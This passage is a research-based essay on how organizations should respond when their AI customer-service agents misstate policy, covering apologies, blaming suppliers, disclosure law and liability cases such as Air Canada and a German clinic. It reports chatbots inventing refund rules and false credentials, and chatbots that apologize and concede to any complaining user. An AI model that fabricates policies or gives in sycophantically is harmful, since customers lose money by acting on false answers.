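The best evidence in favor of scapegoating comes from the second study by Jimenez Barreto and colleagues, in which 586 Americans read about an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. The news story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline's reply then denied responsibility and blamed the customers, with or without an expression of empathy toward them. Participants rated the airline's reputation on a seven-point scale:

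| Airline's reply | Press had blamed customers | Press had blamed the airline, chatbot or developer |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed customers, with empathy | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| Blamed customers, without empathy | 3.96 | 3.46 |

(The paper describes the experiment as comparing stories that blamed the firm with stories that blamed anyone else, but the scores it reports are grouped as above.)

Empathy helped most when the airline's accusation contradicted the news, adding 0.83 points compared with 0.32 when the press had already blamed customers. When the airline showed empathy, its reputation did not depend on whom the press had blamed. An airline seems to do worst when it accuses its customers without empathy after reporters have blamed someone else.

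The paper concludes that mirroring with empathy can significantly reduce reputational damage. But every participant read a reply that blamed the customers, so the experiment shows only that a sympathetic accusation does less damage than a cold one. It can't show that blaming customers works better than apologizing to them, because no participants read an apology or an excuse, or received no reply. Choi's plain apology scored 4.28, the same as one of the sympathetic accusations, but the scores shouldn't be compared because the two experiments used different companies, failures and reputation questions.

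The experiments also produced conflicting results on sympathy, which helped the airline that blamed its customers but did not help Hexxa's denial. One possible reason is that Hexxa denied having used the tool at all and then, in the strongest version, pledged $2 million to address a problem it said it didn't have. Hexxa also expressed its sympathy in bureaucratic language that few people would find comforting, promising to consider "the contextual complexities of our relationships with various stakeholders".

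Mirroring also requires that someone misused the AI. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues give the example of malicious prompt injection, in which hackers write prompts to manipulate an AI system. The invented airline's passenger only asked whether she could have her $380 back. Anyone who reads her transcript can see that she used the chatbot as intended, and a warm tone won't change that.

An airline that unfairly blames its passenger might, unfortunately, still persuade some strangers. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which jurors were more suspicious of injured people than the popular idea of juries out to punish rich companies would suggest. Their own jurors also shifted some of the AI's blame to the victim or the user. But the passenger knows what she asked and would presumably be furious, and so might other customers who could imagine asking the same thing.

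Some customers manipulate agents into making concessions, and the organization may say so if it has evidence. It should still explain why the agent could make the concession, because the next manipulative customer will try the same thing.

### Did the organization make a mistake or mislead people?

Research on broken trust suggests that the best response depends on what kind of failure people think they have seen. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), the psychologist Peter Kim and colleagues had participants judge a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client, either through not knowing the tax rules well enough (a failure of competence) or deliberately (a failure of integrity). An apology restored more trust than a denial after the failure of competence, but a denial restored more after the failure of integrity.

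The usual explanation is that competent people make mistakes, so admitting one does little damage, while a single dishonest act makes people suspect a dishonest character. In *When More Blame Is Better Than Less* (2006), Kim and colleagues found that an apology accepting all the blame worked better than one placing some of it on outside causes after a failure of competence, but worse after a failure of integrity.

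A misstated policy is usually a failure of competence. The agent lacked the right document or misapplied it, and nobody meant to deceive the customer. If Kim's findings apply to companies, the airline should apologize without blaming its supplier or its customers. If an organization told its agent to mislead people, however, the failure is one of integrity.

Customers may not be able to tell an AI's mistake from a company's decision. When Cursor's agent invented a one-device rule, angry customers thought the company had imposed it out of greed. The explanation that a bot had made it up made the problem look like a failure of competence rather than integrity. Correcting that kind of misunderstanding may be the best reason to mention the AI, and a company can do it without denying responsibility.

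Blaming the AI doesn't always reduce the damage, because people can find invention worse than a mix-up even when a machine does it. One participant in *Who's Sorry Now* saw a difference between a chatbot that confuses time zones and one that makes up "an entirely fictional article". A made-up refund rule is closer to the fictional article.

An organization can also turn the first kind of failure into the second by refusing to correct it. Until a customer complains, the people who run the agent may not know that it is giving a false answer. Once they have the transcript, they are deliberately misleading people if they let the agent keep giving that answer or claim that it never did.

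At that point the organization has no good option. Kim's 2004 research found that denial worked better than an apology after dishonesty, but that an apology worked better when evidence of guilt appeared afterwards, and here the customer already has the evidence. An apology would confirm that the organization had been dishonest, and the transcript would contradict a denial. It would have been much better off admitting the error before dishonesty became an issue.

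Refusing to correct a rule is different from refusing to pay, though. Air Canada told its passenger that it had noted the chatbot's error but still declined to refund the fare difference. Some people would call that dishonest and others stingy but straightforward. We can't tell from Kim's experiments which view most customers would take, because they tested trust in an individual applicant whom nobody was asking for money.

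Choi's results also don't fit Kim's findings perfectly. Many people would regard a hiring tool that favors men as a moral failure, so we might expect from Kim's findings that denial would do well, but the apology did better. Participants may have seen the bias as bad engineering, or they may have treated the news report as proof and disbelieved the denial.

### Blaming the supplier

Unlike an organization's own chatbot, its supplier is an outside party and can be the cause of an error. If the supplier changes the model behind an agent, the agent may start misstating policies it used to state correctly, and the organization may have had no warning.

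Experiments provide almost no evidence on whether blaming the developer helps. Some participants in the airline study read a news story that blamed the developer, but the airline always replied by blaming its customers. The paper also combines these stories with those that blamed the airline or the chatbot, so we can't isolate the effect of blaming the developer even in the news story.

One well-known case suggests that distancing itself from a supplier may do little to protect an organization. In 2023, *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations that it had published AI-written articles, which Wang and Laufer note appeared under invented authors' names. The magazine ended its partnership with a content company, but Live Science's list entry is about *Sports Illustrated* and mentions the supplier only as "a content company". Readers had seen the articles in the magazine, and most of them associated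 the scandal with it.

Airline customers are in the same position, since they chose the airline and have usually never heard of its supplier. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the company that deploys an AI and the one that develops the model can decide by contract, or in a later settlement, how to share the cost of a malfunction. The invented airline could refund the passenger's $380 and then ask its supplier for the money. If it tells her to take the matter up with the supplier, she has to sort out a contract she has never seen.

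Legislators sometimes divide fault this way too. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that assigns relative fault to AI developers and deployers. But the law covers discrimination in important decisions, so it would not help an airline whose AI agent misstated a refund rule, and customers can still direct all their anger at a company that is legally only 40% at fault.

Blaming the supplier also carries a practical risk, because the supplier can publicly dispute the claim. It may say that its model worked as intended and that the airline loaded last year's fare rules, and it may have records to prove it. Then the story is about two companies arguing over whose fault it was, while the passenger still hasn't got her money.

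Sometimes an organization should name its supplier, because the same fault may be misleading other companies' customers. It can do this without scapegoating if it also accepts responsibility, for example: "A fault in our supplier's software caused this answer. We chose that software, and we are responsible for its answers." Torkestani and Mansouri recommend acknowledging one's own role as part of the response to failures that involve several parties.

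### Blaming "AI" makes people doubt other AI

An organization that blames AI in general may also damage trust in its other software. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2022), a study of AI failures in government services, found that people who learned of one AI system's failure expected more trouble from another AI system than people who learned of a human's failure expected from another human. The researchers attributed this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than they see humans.

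Wang and Laufer cite this research to show that AI systems seem alike, but their warning that one company's AI crisis can spread to others builds on their own earlier model of crisis spillover. In that model, a crisis spreads only if people readily connect the second company with the first, for instance because both are airlines with chatbots, and think the failure reveals a problem common to the whole group. A company that says "AI sometimes gets things wrong" helps to meet the second condition, because it tells customers that the error came from something all AI agents share.

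De Freitas also lists a loss of trust in other AI systems among the typical reactions to a failure. For an airline, those systems could be its own agents for baggage, bookings and frequent-flyer points. Even if blaming the refund agent made customers somewhat more lenient about the refund, it might also make them stop trusting the other agents. No experiment has compared the two effects.

Wang and Laufer's real-world examples are weaker than the experiments. Wang and Laufer report that the stock prices of competitors such as Waymo and Zoox fell after a self-driving car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a pedestrian. Neither competitor had its own stock price at the time, because Alphabet owned Waymo and Amazon owned Zoox. Regulators may well have become more cautious about the whole industry, but the claim about stock prices isn't evidence that they did.

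They advise companies caught up in someone else's crisis to explain how they differ and to support the explanation with evidence, such as technical documents or an outside endorsement. Their example is Bank of America, which responded to a privacy breach at the facial recognition company Clearview AI with "We're not a client of Clearview." Denial makes sense there because the bank wasn't involved and anyone with the client list could check.

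The same advice would help an organization that did make the error. An airline that says "Our refund agent was using last year's fare rules" limits the damage better than one that says "AI makes mistakes", because customers have less reason to suspect its baggage agent too. But the airline should first check that the baggage agent isn't also using old documents. If it is, customers are right to distrust it, and reassuring them would be a disservice.

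Companies that sell AI have a stronger reason to avoid blaming it, and may prefer to blame a person. Microsoft once published a travel article that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists and suggested visiting "on an empty stomach". Microsoft attributed the article to "human error", according to Truthout's *Blaming Workers for AI Shortcomings*. The company said that algorithmic techniques and human review had produced the text, without a large language model or AI system. Truthout called it disingenuous to blame a human reviewer for words that a machine had surely generated, although it admitted that outsiders couldn't know exactly what had happened.

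Blaming human error may have protected Microsoft's AI products from suspicion, but SCCT treats human error as preventable, and people hold organizations more responsible for preventable crises. An airline has no AI products to protect, so it would gain little by blaming an employee for failing to catch its chatbot's mistake. Passengers might also reasonably wonder why the airline relied on one employee to catch a false refund rule.

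## What should the apology say, who should give it, and how soon?

An organization that accepts its agent's error, instead of blaming the AI, the supplier or an employee, still has to decide what to say. People respond differently to "We apologize for any confusion" than to "We gave you a false answer, and that was our fault." The organization also has to decide who will apologize, and whether to do it before anyone complains.

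### The parts of an apology

Lewicki, Polin and Lount (2016), in *An Exploration of the Structure of Effective Apologies*, divided apologies into six components and tested them on 755 people. The invented airline might express them like this:

| Component | The airline's version | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment of responsibility | "That was our mistake." | First |
| Offer of repair | "We are refunding your ticket." | Second |
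| Expression of regret | "We are sorry." | Roughly tied for third |
| Explanation | "Our agent had lost its connection to our fare rules." | Roughly tied for third |
| Declaration of repentance | "We will not let this happen again." | Roughly tied for third |
| Request for forgiveness | "Please forgive us." | Last |

Participants imagined hiring an accountant who had once filed an incorrect tax return for a client, much as in Kim's research on trust. In the first experiment, 333 adults were told only which components the accountant's apology contained. In the second, 422 students read the apology itself. Both groups rated how effective, credible and adequate the apology was, and apologies with more components scored higher. Ohio State University's press release, *The six elements of an effective apology, according to science* (2016), gives the ranking of the components, which varied slightly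 between the two experiments.

The components had the same relative value whether the accountant had been ignorant or dishonest, although people accepted apologies for dishonesty less readily. So an organization whose customers aren't sure whether it was ignorant or dishonest doesn't need a different apology for each suspicion.

The participants were judging one person's apology, and a company's might work differently. *The acceptance of responsibility and expressions of regret in organizational apologies* (Pace, Fediuk and Botero, 2010) tested an organization's response to its own wrongdoing. Some versions accepted responsibility explicitly, some only implied it and some left it out, and each came with or without an expression of regret. Responsibility and regret both affected the organization's reputation and how angry people felt. Apologies did more good when they accepted responsibility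 explicitly. This is a reason to avoid phrases like "Apologies about the confusion here," which Cursor's co-founder used, because they leave readers to work out who caused the confusion.

In a study that Boyd of Northeastern University co-wrote, 151 people read real apologies by 25 chief executives and rated how willing they were to forgive and trust the executives. Accepting responsibility made no significant difference, but the other six components the researchers looked for did, including remorse, restitution and reform. Perhaps nearly all the executives accepted responsibility in some form, which would leave little to compare. Or people may have heard "I take full responsibility" so often that it no longer impresses them unless the executive also does something about the problem.

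### Explain, sympathize or just say sorry?

The most relevant test of wording for AI errors is *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 experiment with 162 participants. The researchers preregistered it, meaning they recorded their plan before collecting data. Participants followed chats between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot that had made one of three errors. It gave her the wrong reservation time, cited a nonexistent article, or suggested nursing and teaching when she asked about careers, apparently because she was a woman.

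Each time, participants chose between two of three apologies. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one described how the error might have affected Alice. The chatbot followed every apology with the same correction.

| Error | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between all three |
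| Biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Across all three errors combined, people preferred explanatory apologies. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, but 12% of those who rejected one thought the chatbot was making excuses or shifting blame. People who chose the rote apology mostly liked that it was short.

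The lack of a clear preference after the invented article matters here because an invented refund rule is a similar error. The researchers suggest that people don't yet know what to expect from a machine that makes things up. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot explained this error poorly. After giving the wrong reservation time, it said it had not accounted for the time zone, a specific mistake it could avoid next time. After inventing the article, it said it generates responses from patterns in its training data "without realtime verification". In Weiner's terms, that is a stable cause, which gives Alice reason to expect more invented articles. Because both the error and the quality of the explanation differed, the experiment can't separate their effects.

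Applying these results to an organization takes some care, because the chatbot apologized for itself, in private and within seconds, and Alice had lost little more than some time. The correction also satisfied her in every version, whereas the passenger who gave up a $380 ticket needs more than the correct rule. Because the chatbot always apologized, the experiment can't show that an apology was better than a plain correction.

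The preference for explanations may be even stronger when they come from the organization rather than its chatbot, though nobody seems to have tested this. A chatbot generates its account of an error the same way it generated the original answer, so the account may be just as wrong, while an airline can check its records to find out what happened and take responsibility for the explanation.

*Who's Sorry Now* reviews earlier research that also supports saying more than "sorry." People thought robots were more capable when the robots apologized and gave a plan to fix the error. In another study, acknowledging and explaining an error built more trust than compensation alone, although compensation may have satisfied people more at the time.

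### Which fix should the organization announce?

Companies often promise more human oversight after an automated system fails. In 2017, after a Facebook algorithm caused anti-Semitic ads to be displayed, Sheryl Sandberg, then the company's chief operating officer, promised "more human review and oversight". Srinivasan and Abi tested this kind of promise in their study M1 and found that people can respond badly to it.

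In M1, 368 adults read about the same cruise control recall as in Study 2, again blamed on either an algorithm or Fiat Chrysler's employees. They then read that Fiat Chrysler had promised either more technological supervision of its manufacturing or more supervision by managers. The table shows how they rated the brand on a seven-point scale. M1 had no group that read about the error without a promised fix, so the last column takes those scores from Study 2.

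| Source of the error | Promised technological supervision | Promised human supervision | No promise (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.71 | 4.13 | 4.59 |
| Employees | 4.15 | 4.63 | 4.17 |

After the algorithm's error, the brand scored 0.58 points higher when it promised technological supervision than when it promised human supervision. After the employees' error, promising human supervision worked better. People seem to have wanted the fix to match the source of the error. The comparison with Study 2 is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that promising human supervision of the algorithm hurt the brand, while promising technological supervision helped very little.

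Srinivasan and Abi conclude that after an algorithm's error, companies should publicize technological supervision and keep quiet about human supervision, which they concede "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". This is poor guidance for customer service. Car buyers don't expect to speak to the manager who supervises the factory's software, but a customer who was wrongly promised a refund often wants to speak to a person. Access to a human employee is then part of fixing the mistake, and M1 didn't offer it to anyone.

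The participants also barely distinguished between the promises. Those who read about human supervision rated the likelihood of more human supervision at 5.41 out of 7, while those who read about technological supervision rated it at 5.06. That small difference is a weak basis for hiding a useful safeguard from customers.

An airline can take a more modest lesson from M1, which is to describe a fix that fits the fault, such as "The software now checks every refund answer against our fare rules." "Our staff will keep a closer eye on the chatbot" may not reassure people, since they could wonder how staff would catch an error among thousands of chats. The airline can also give the phone number of someone who can help, provided that the software does make this check and the person can help.

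### Can the AI agent apologize for itself?

An agent has often apologized before an employee sees the complaint. In October 2024, a user told Microsoft Copilot that one of its wrong answers had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that" and wanted to "help make things right". It offered to look up the correct information but did not offer to replace the money.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) use this exchange to argue that chatbots can give at most a rote apology, like the recorded apology for a delay that customers hear on hold. They contrast it with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve typical features, including accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it, committing to reform, and feeling sorrow or guilt.

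A lesser apology can still be genuine, so falling short of Smith's ideal doesn't settle the matter. Magnus and colleagues therefore make two further arguments:

- An apology is an act, like an umpire's call, and not just a report. The person apologizing has to take a stance toward something they did themselves. A chatbot writes "I" because people do in its training data, which doesn't give it a first-person point of view.
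- Accepting an apology presupposes that the other party is accountable and can commit to behaving differently. A chatbot may not remember the conversation tomorrow, and even if its answers improve, the improvement doesn't come from a decision that it expressed in the apology.

Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots have anything like beliefs, and argue that beliefs would at most let a chatbot make assertions, while an apology takes more. They also argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry only produces beliefs about the chatbot. People already pretend that a chatbot's statements are testimony, but that is useful because it directs them to facts they can check. The authors allow that a better system could convey something useful by apologizing more strongly for worse errors, or by refusing to apologize when it was right.

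*Who's Sorry Now*, whose authors include all three philosophers, avoids the dispute by treating the chatbot's words as something users can easily imagine is an apology. Its participants had clear preferences among such apologies after two of the three errors. So a chatbot's apology can please people even if Magnus and colleagues are right about what it is.

Neither an AI agent nor a company feels guilt, but a company can accept responsibility, change its procedures and pay compensation. If a manager approves an apology and the agent delivers it, the apology comes from the company, just as it would in a letter. But if the agent produces an apology that no employee knows about, nobody has committed to anything.

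Unsupervised apologies also carry a practical risk because, as Magnus and colleagues point out, chatbots tend to apologize whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. A passenger who objects to a correct answer about a non-refundable fare could get "I'm sorry, you're right," and conclude that she is owed a refund. When a customer disputes an answer, the agent's safest response is probably to say that it may have been wrong and pass the conversation to someone with the authority to settle it.

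### Who should sign the statement?

A person probably should. In an experiment by Ayman Alhammad and two colleagues at the University of Kansas, 447 students read a press release from a chocolate company whose product had made people sick after an employee tampered with it. The release named either a spokesperson called Chris Smith or an AI system as its author, but the wording was otherwise the same. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial intelligence loses out to humans in credibility during corporate crisis responses*, gives the scores on a seven-point scale:

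| Rating | Human author | AI author |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the author | 4.40 | 4.11 |
| Credibility of the message | 4.82 | 4.38 |
| Company's reputation | 4.84 | 4.49 |

It made no significant difference whether the release apologized, sympathized or just gave information. This seems to contradict the research on apology components, but the culprit was a rogue employee, and readers may not have thought the company had much to apologize for. An airline that put an unreliable agent on its own website can't count on readers being as lenient.

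Alhammad wrote all the releases, so the students were reacting to the label and not to the quality of AI writing. Cameron Piercy, one of the researchers, thinks accountability explains their reaction, saying in the University of Kansas' *Study finds news releases written by humans more credible than AI content* that "the public can't hang responsibility on a machine".

*How warm-versus competent-toned AI apologies affect trust and forgiveness* (2025) tested apologies with 464 participants. Participants considered an apology less sincere and felt more negatively about it when they believed an AI had written it, but a warm tone reduced this effect. Ray's *Generating Credibility in a Crisis* (Florida State University, 2024) likewise found that young adults were suspicious of crisis messages written by AI, though labeling the messages might reduce people's uncertainty about them.

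In an older experiment, Travis Loof of the University of South Dakota and colleagues gave people a release about contaminated products from either "Chatbot AI Agent" or a media representative called Pat Kelly. They found almost no difference in trust, reputation or credibility. Loof, Ehlers and colleagues write in *Artificial Intelligence in Crisis Communication* that the release used a rebuild response, the SCCT category that includes apologies. The data date from 2019, when few people had dealt with a fluent chatbot, so Loof planned to repeat the study.

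None of these experiments involved an AI apologizing for an AI's mistake. Customers who have just learned that an airline's AI agent invents rules would presumably be even more wary of an apology from that agent, but nobody has tested this.

Which person should speak depends on how serious the matter is. *Crisis leadership*, an analysis of more than 30 crises, concludes that a chief executive should speak when the organization has to revise earlier statements or when people question its integrity. The chief executive should also speak at the start if the organization has done something wrong, but should stay away at the height of the crisis. Those crises were presumably much larger than a dispute over one passenger's refund. If a chief executive apologizes for a $380 mistake, people may think it was part of something bigger.

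If the error affected only one customer, the apology should probably come from an employee who can also approve the refund. Customers may sympathize more readily with an employee than with an executive, but they will have less faith in a promise of money from someone who can't approve it. A senior leader should sign the apology if the agent misinformed hundreds of people or if the organization is retracting an earlier denial of the error.

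### Speaking before someone else does

Crisis researchers say an organization is "stealing thunder" when it reveals a problem before anyone else does. Beldad, Laar and Hegner (2018) tested this on 273 Dutch participants in *Should the shady steal thunder*. They varied who revealed the problem, whether the organization had a good reputation, and whether it had sold a harmful product or done something immoral. When organizations with a good reputation revealed the problem themselves, participants trusted them more and were more willing to buy from them. An organization whose chatbot has already been in the news may not benefit as much.

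*Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that early disclosure worked only when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was trying to persuade them. A notice that opens with "In keeping with our commitment to transparency" draws attention to that aim, so the organization would do better to open with the correct rule.

When an AI agent misstates policy, the customer usually has the evidence before the organization does. The passenger has her transcript and can post it whenever she likes. At Cursor, customers were canceling before the company had replied. An organization can rarely be the first to make such an error public, but it can still be the first to tell everyone else who received the same answer. If its staff find the error while reading transcripts, it can disclose it before any customer knows about it.

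Finding the cause of a false answer can take days, so a quick explanation may be wrong. But on the first day the organization can stop the agent from answering that question, publish the correct rule and say that it is investigating, as long as someone who applies the rule checks the correction. It can explain the cause once it has reliable information.

### Finding everyone who got the false answer

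When an employee misinforms customers over the phone, there may be no record of who heard what. AI agents usually leave logs of their conversations, which an organization can search. Suppose the invented airline finds that a software update on March 3 cut its agent off from the fare rules. The passenger complained on March 17, and the agent had 40,000 conversations in between. The airline could proceed like this:

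1. Staff save the logs before any routine deletion. They also save the records of which documents the agent consulted and which version of the model and its instructions was running.
2. They put the passenger's question to the agent as it was before and after the update, several times each, to confirm when the false answers began.
3. They search for conversations about illness and refunds. Searching for the passenger's exact answer would miss most of them, because the agent words each reply differently, so they use another AI model to sort conversations by meaning. It picks out 1,200. Employees read these and find the false promise in 310.
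4. They read a random 500 of the remaining 38,800 conversations to see what the search missed. If one of them contains the false promise, the best estimate is that about 78 do in total, although the true number could be anywhere from two to more than 400. They should then widen the search.
5. They match the conversations to customers through logins, booking numbers and email addresses. They write first to people who have not yet canceled, because those people can still avoid a loss.

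Each message should quote the false answer, give the correct rule and tell the customer what to do next. If it says only that "some information you received may have been inaccurate", customers have to guess which information was wrong, and most will not try.

For customers whose conversations were anonymous, the airline can post a notice on the page where they use the agent and have the agent give the correction to anyone who asks about refunds. An organization that deletes its logs after a few days can't do much of this. Privacy law may limit how long it can keep conversations, so it should consider corrections when it sets the retention period.

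The experiments on stealing thunder tested public announcements, not private messages to people unaware of the problem. Such messages will prompt some claims the organization would otherwise never have received. The better argument for sending them is Coombs's rule that people must first learn how to protect themselves, regardless of the effect on the airline's reputation.

### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

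Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure that those people are clearly told they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. The law makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but that would hardly cover an unlabeled agent with a human name, like Cursor's "Sam". An airline that has an agent built and launches it under its own name can count as the provider. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

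Article 50 can also apply to an apology written by AI. If an organization publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, it must disclose that an AI produced the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An AI-generated correction of a city chatbot's false legal advice could easily fall under this rule. Having a named official read, edit and sign the statement would satisfy the exception and, judging by the Kansas evidence, would also make the statement more credible.

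The United States has no general federal rule of this kind, and state laws differ. Since 2019, California has banned deceiving people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. Utah generally requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks. Maine passed a law in 2025 requiring a clear notice if a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it was human.

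None of these rules requires an organization to tell customers that an answer was false, and none excuses a false answer because the agent was labeled as AI. Customers who see the label know they are talking to an AI, but they still can't tell which of its answers to doubt.

### Does an apology admit liability?

Lawyers often object to apologies like the ones above. *The organizational apology* describes corporate lawyers warning managers that a court might read an apology as an admission of liability. *How to tell the crisis* describes tension between lawyers and crisis teams as well established, because crisis teams want quick and full disclosure.

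This objection largely fails in British Columbia, where Air Canada lost its case. The province's Apology Act of 2006 protects words or actions that express regret, sympathy or contrition, even if they also admit fault. They do not count as an admission of liability, and a court must not consider them when deciding who was at fault. The Act defines "court" to include tribunals, so it covers small disputes like Moffatt's. It also prevents an apology from voiding the organization's insurance, which matters because some policies forbid the insured to admit fault.

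Other places protect less, or protect different things:

| Place | What the law protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia | Apologies, including admissions of fault | Possibly, facts that the organization states alongside the apology |
| Hong Kong | Apologies, admissions of fault and accompanying facts | Those facts, in exceptional cases |
| England and Wales | An apology does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty | A court may still hear the apology as evidence, and the rule does not mention breach of contract |
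| California | Expressions of sympathy to accident victims and their families | Admissions of fault, and ordinary disputes over money |

Many other American states protect only expressions of sympathy, or only apologies by doctors and hospitals. US federal courts generally don't admit offers to settle a disputed claim as evidence of whether the claim is valid, but a press statement isn't a settlement offer.

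Where the law protects only expressions of sympathy, the legally safest wording is something like "We regret any inconvenience." But Pace and colleagues would expect such an apology to do less good, because it doesn't accept responsibility.

Apologizing for a misstated policy often carries less legal risk than apologizing for an injury, because the customer already has the false answer in writing. Moffatt's screenshot and Air Canada's webpage were enough to show that the chatbot had been wrong, so an apology would have added little evidence against the airline.

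The explanation carries more legal risk than the word "sorry". Moffatt also had to show that the airline had been careless, and a statement such as "We had known about this fault since January" would help a customer prove carelessness. An apology statute may not cover that sentence, and the underlying logs would still exist even if it did. A lawyer should check the explanation closely, especially if the agent gave hundreds of people the same answer, since all of them could quote the explanation. But if customers need a true fact to protect themselves, leaving it out may cause a worse problem when they learn it later.

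### A model statement

The invented airline could send the statement below, signed by its head of customer service, Dana Reyes, to the customers it has identified and post it on its website. Nobody has tested the statement as a whole, and much of the evidence for its parts comes from studies in which people read about invented companies or a dishonest accountant.

| Sentence | Reason for including it |
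|---|---|
| "Our lowest fare is not refundable, even if you are ill." | Coombs puts the information that people need to protect themselves first. |
| "Between March 3 and March 17, our AI agent told some customers that it was." | The dates let customers tell whether the error affects them. Acknowledging the facts is also the first feature of a serious apology in the list that Magnus and colleagues use. |
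| "That was our mistake, and we are sorry." | Responsibility was the most important component for Lewicki and colleagues, and Pace and colleagues found that an organization should state it explicitly. |
| "A software update had cut the agent off from our fare rules." | In *Who's Sorry Now*, people preferred an explanation after a simple factual error, where the cause was specific. |
| "We have reconnected it, and the software now checks every refund answer against those rules." | Srinivasan and Abi found that people preferred a technological fix after an algorithm's error, though in a car recall. |
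| "If you canceled because of that answer, we will refund your ticket." | An offer of repair came second for Lewicki and colleagues. The airline can write this only if it has decided to pay. |
| "To speak to a member of my team, call this number." | No experiment here tested this, but a customer whom software has misled may not want to sort it out with more software. The words "my team" also remind readers that a person signed the statement, which made a company more credible in the study that Dolan describes. |

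## Must the organization honor what its agent said, and should it do so anyway?

The invented airline can offer refunds in its public statement only if it has decided to pay them, and the law may require it to pay. A customer who believed an AI agent can argue that the answer became a contract, that she lost money by relying on it, or that the company broke consumer-protection law. Each claim has its own legal test, so the company may owe her money even if the answer was not a contract.

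| Legal route | What the claimant must show | Usual result of winning | What tends to defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An offer that a reasonable customer would take seriously, an acceptance, and something given in return | What the agent promised | An obvious mistake, bad faith or vague terms |
| Reliance | A false statement or a promise, a good reason to believe it, and a resulting loss | The money the customer lost by believing it | No loss, or no good reason to believe it |
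| Consumer protection | A misleading statement that could sway an ordinary customer's decision | An order to stop, a fine, and sometimes compensation | A true statement, or one too trivial to matter |

The details vary by country, and few courts have applied any of these rules to an AI agent.

### When the answer is a contract

In *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024) explain that under American law a chatbot is not a person, so it can't make a contract or be a company's legal agent. But a company can make a contract through a chatbot, just as it can through a vending machine. They borrow an example from a standard summary of agency law, in which a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills him later. When the dog starts making extra trips, the owner must pay for that beer too, because the shopkeeper had no way of knowing that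 he hadn't sent the dog.

The test is whether customers could reasonably think the company had approved the chatbot for the purpose. A link that invites people to have a "Customer Smart Assistant" solve their order problems supports that belief. A chatbot that only tracks parcels is a weaker basis for claiming free international shipping, because nothing suggests it can set prices.

The customer must also have given something in return. The invented airline's passenger had already paid for her ticket when the agent described the refund, so the payment doesn't count. But she then gave up a seat the airline could resell and sent the doctor's note the agent had asked for. A court might accept that as her side of a bargain. Another passenger who read the same answer and did nothing would have no contract for the refund.

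### When the customer relied on the answer

Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, American courts can enforce a company's promise even without a contract if the company should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. Jake Moffatt won against Air Canada on a related ground, negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal awarded him damages for a careless false statement, so it did not strictly "enforce the chatbot's promise", as Helms and colleagues write. According to Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, the principle was to put Moffatt in the position he would have been in without that statement.

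That principle can lead to a different sum from the one the agent promised. If the passenger had a valid contract, she would get her $380 back. If she can claim only what she lost by relying on the answer, we have to ask what she would have done had she known the truth:

- If she would have flown despite feeling ill, she lost a ticket worth $380.
- If she would have paid $75 to move the flight to another week, she lost $305.
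- If she was too ill to fly and couldn't change the ticket, it was worthless to her anyway, and she lost only what the doctor charged for the note.

A company can sometimes recover the cost of such claims from its AI supplier, as the lawyer Laura Gallagher notes in Pinsent Masons' *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar case decided by an American court as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the AI caused the harm, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much of the fault was the customer's.

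### When nobody has to prove a loss

Under consumer-protection law, a regulator or consumer group can often act before any customer has lost money. The clearest example so far comes from Germany, where in April 2025 someone asked the chatbot of Aesthetify, a company that sells beauty treatments, whether its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were. Both are doctors, known publicly as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", but neither has a specialist qualification, and two of the three specialist titles the chatbot gave them don't exist.

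A consumer association sent a warning letter. Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once, and later added an instruction and a keyword filter to stop the false answers. It admitted the error, calling it a regrettable technical oversight. But it refused to sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repeat, and it didn't pay the association's costs of €260. The association sued, and in May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered Aesthetify to pay the €260 and to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

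The judgment, which the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, addresses several arguments that other companies are likely to make. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside contractor had built it, and that the website texts it drew on contained nothing false about the doctors. The court replied that the company controlled the limits within which the chatbot worked. As proof, it cited how quickly and easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint, and reasoned that the company could have done so before launch.

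Aesthetify also argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and therefore check its answers. The court found no evidence of this and thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it expected customers to distrust it.

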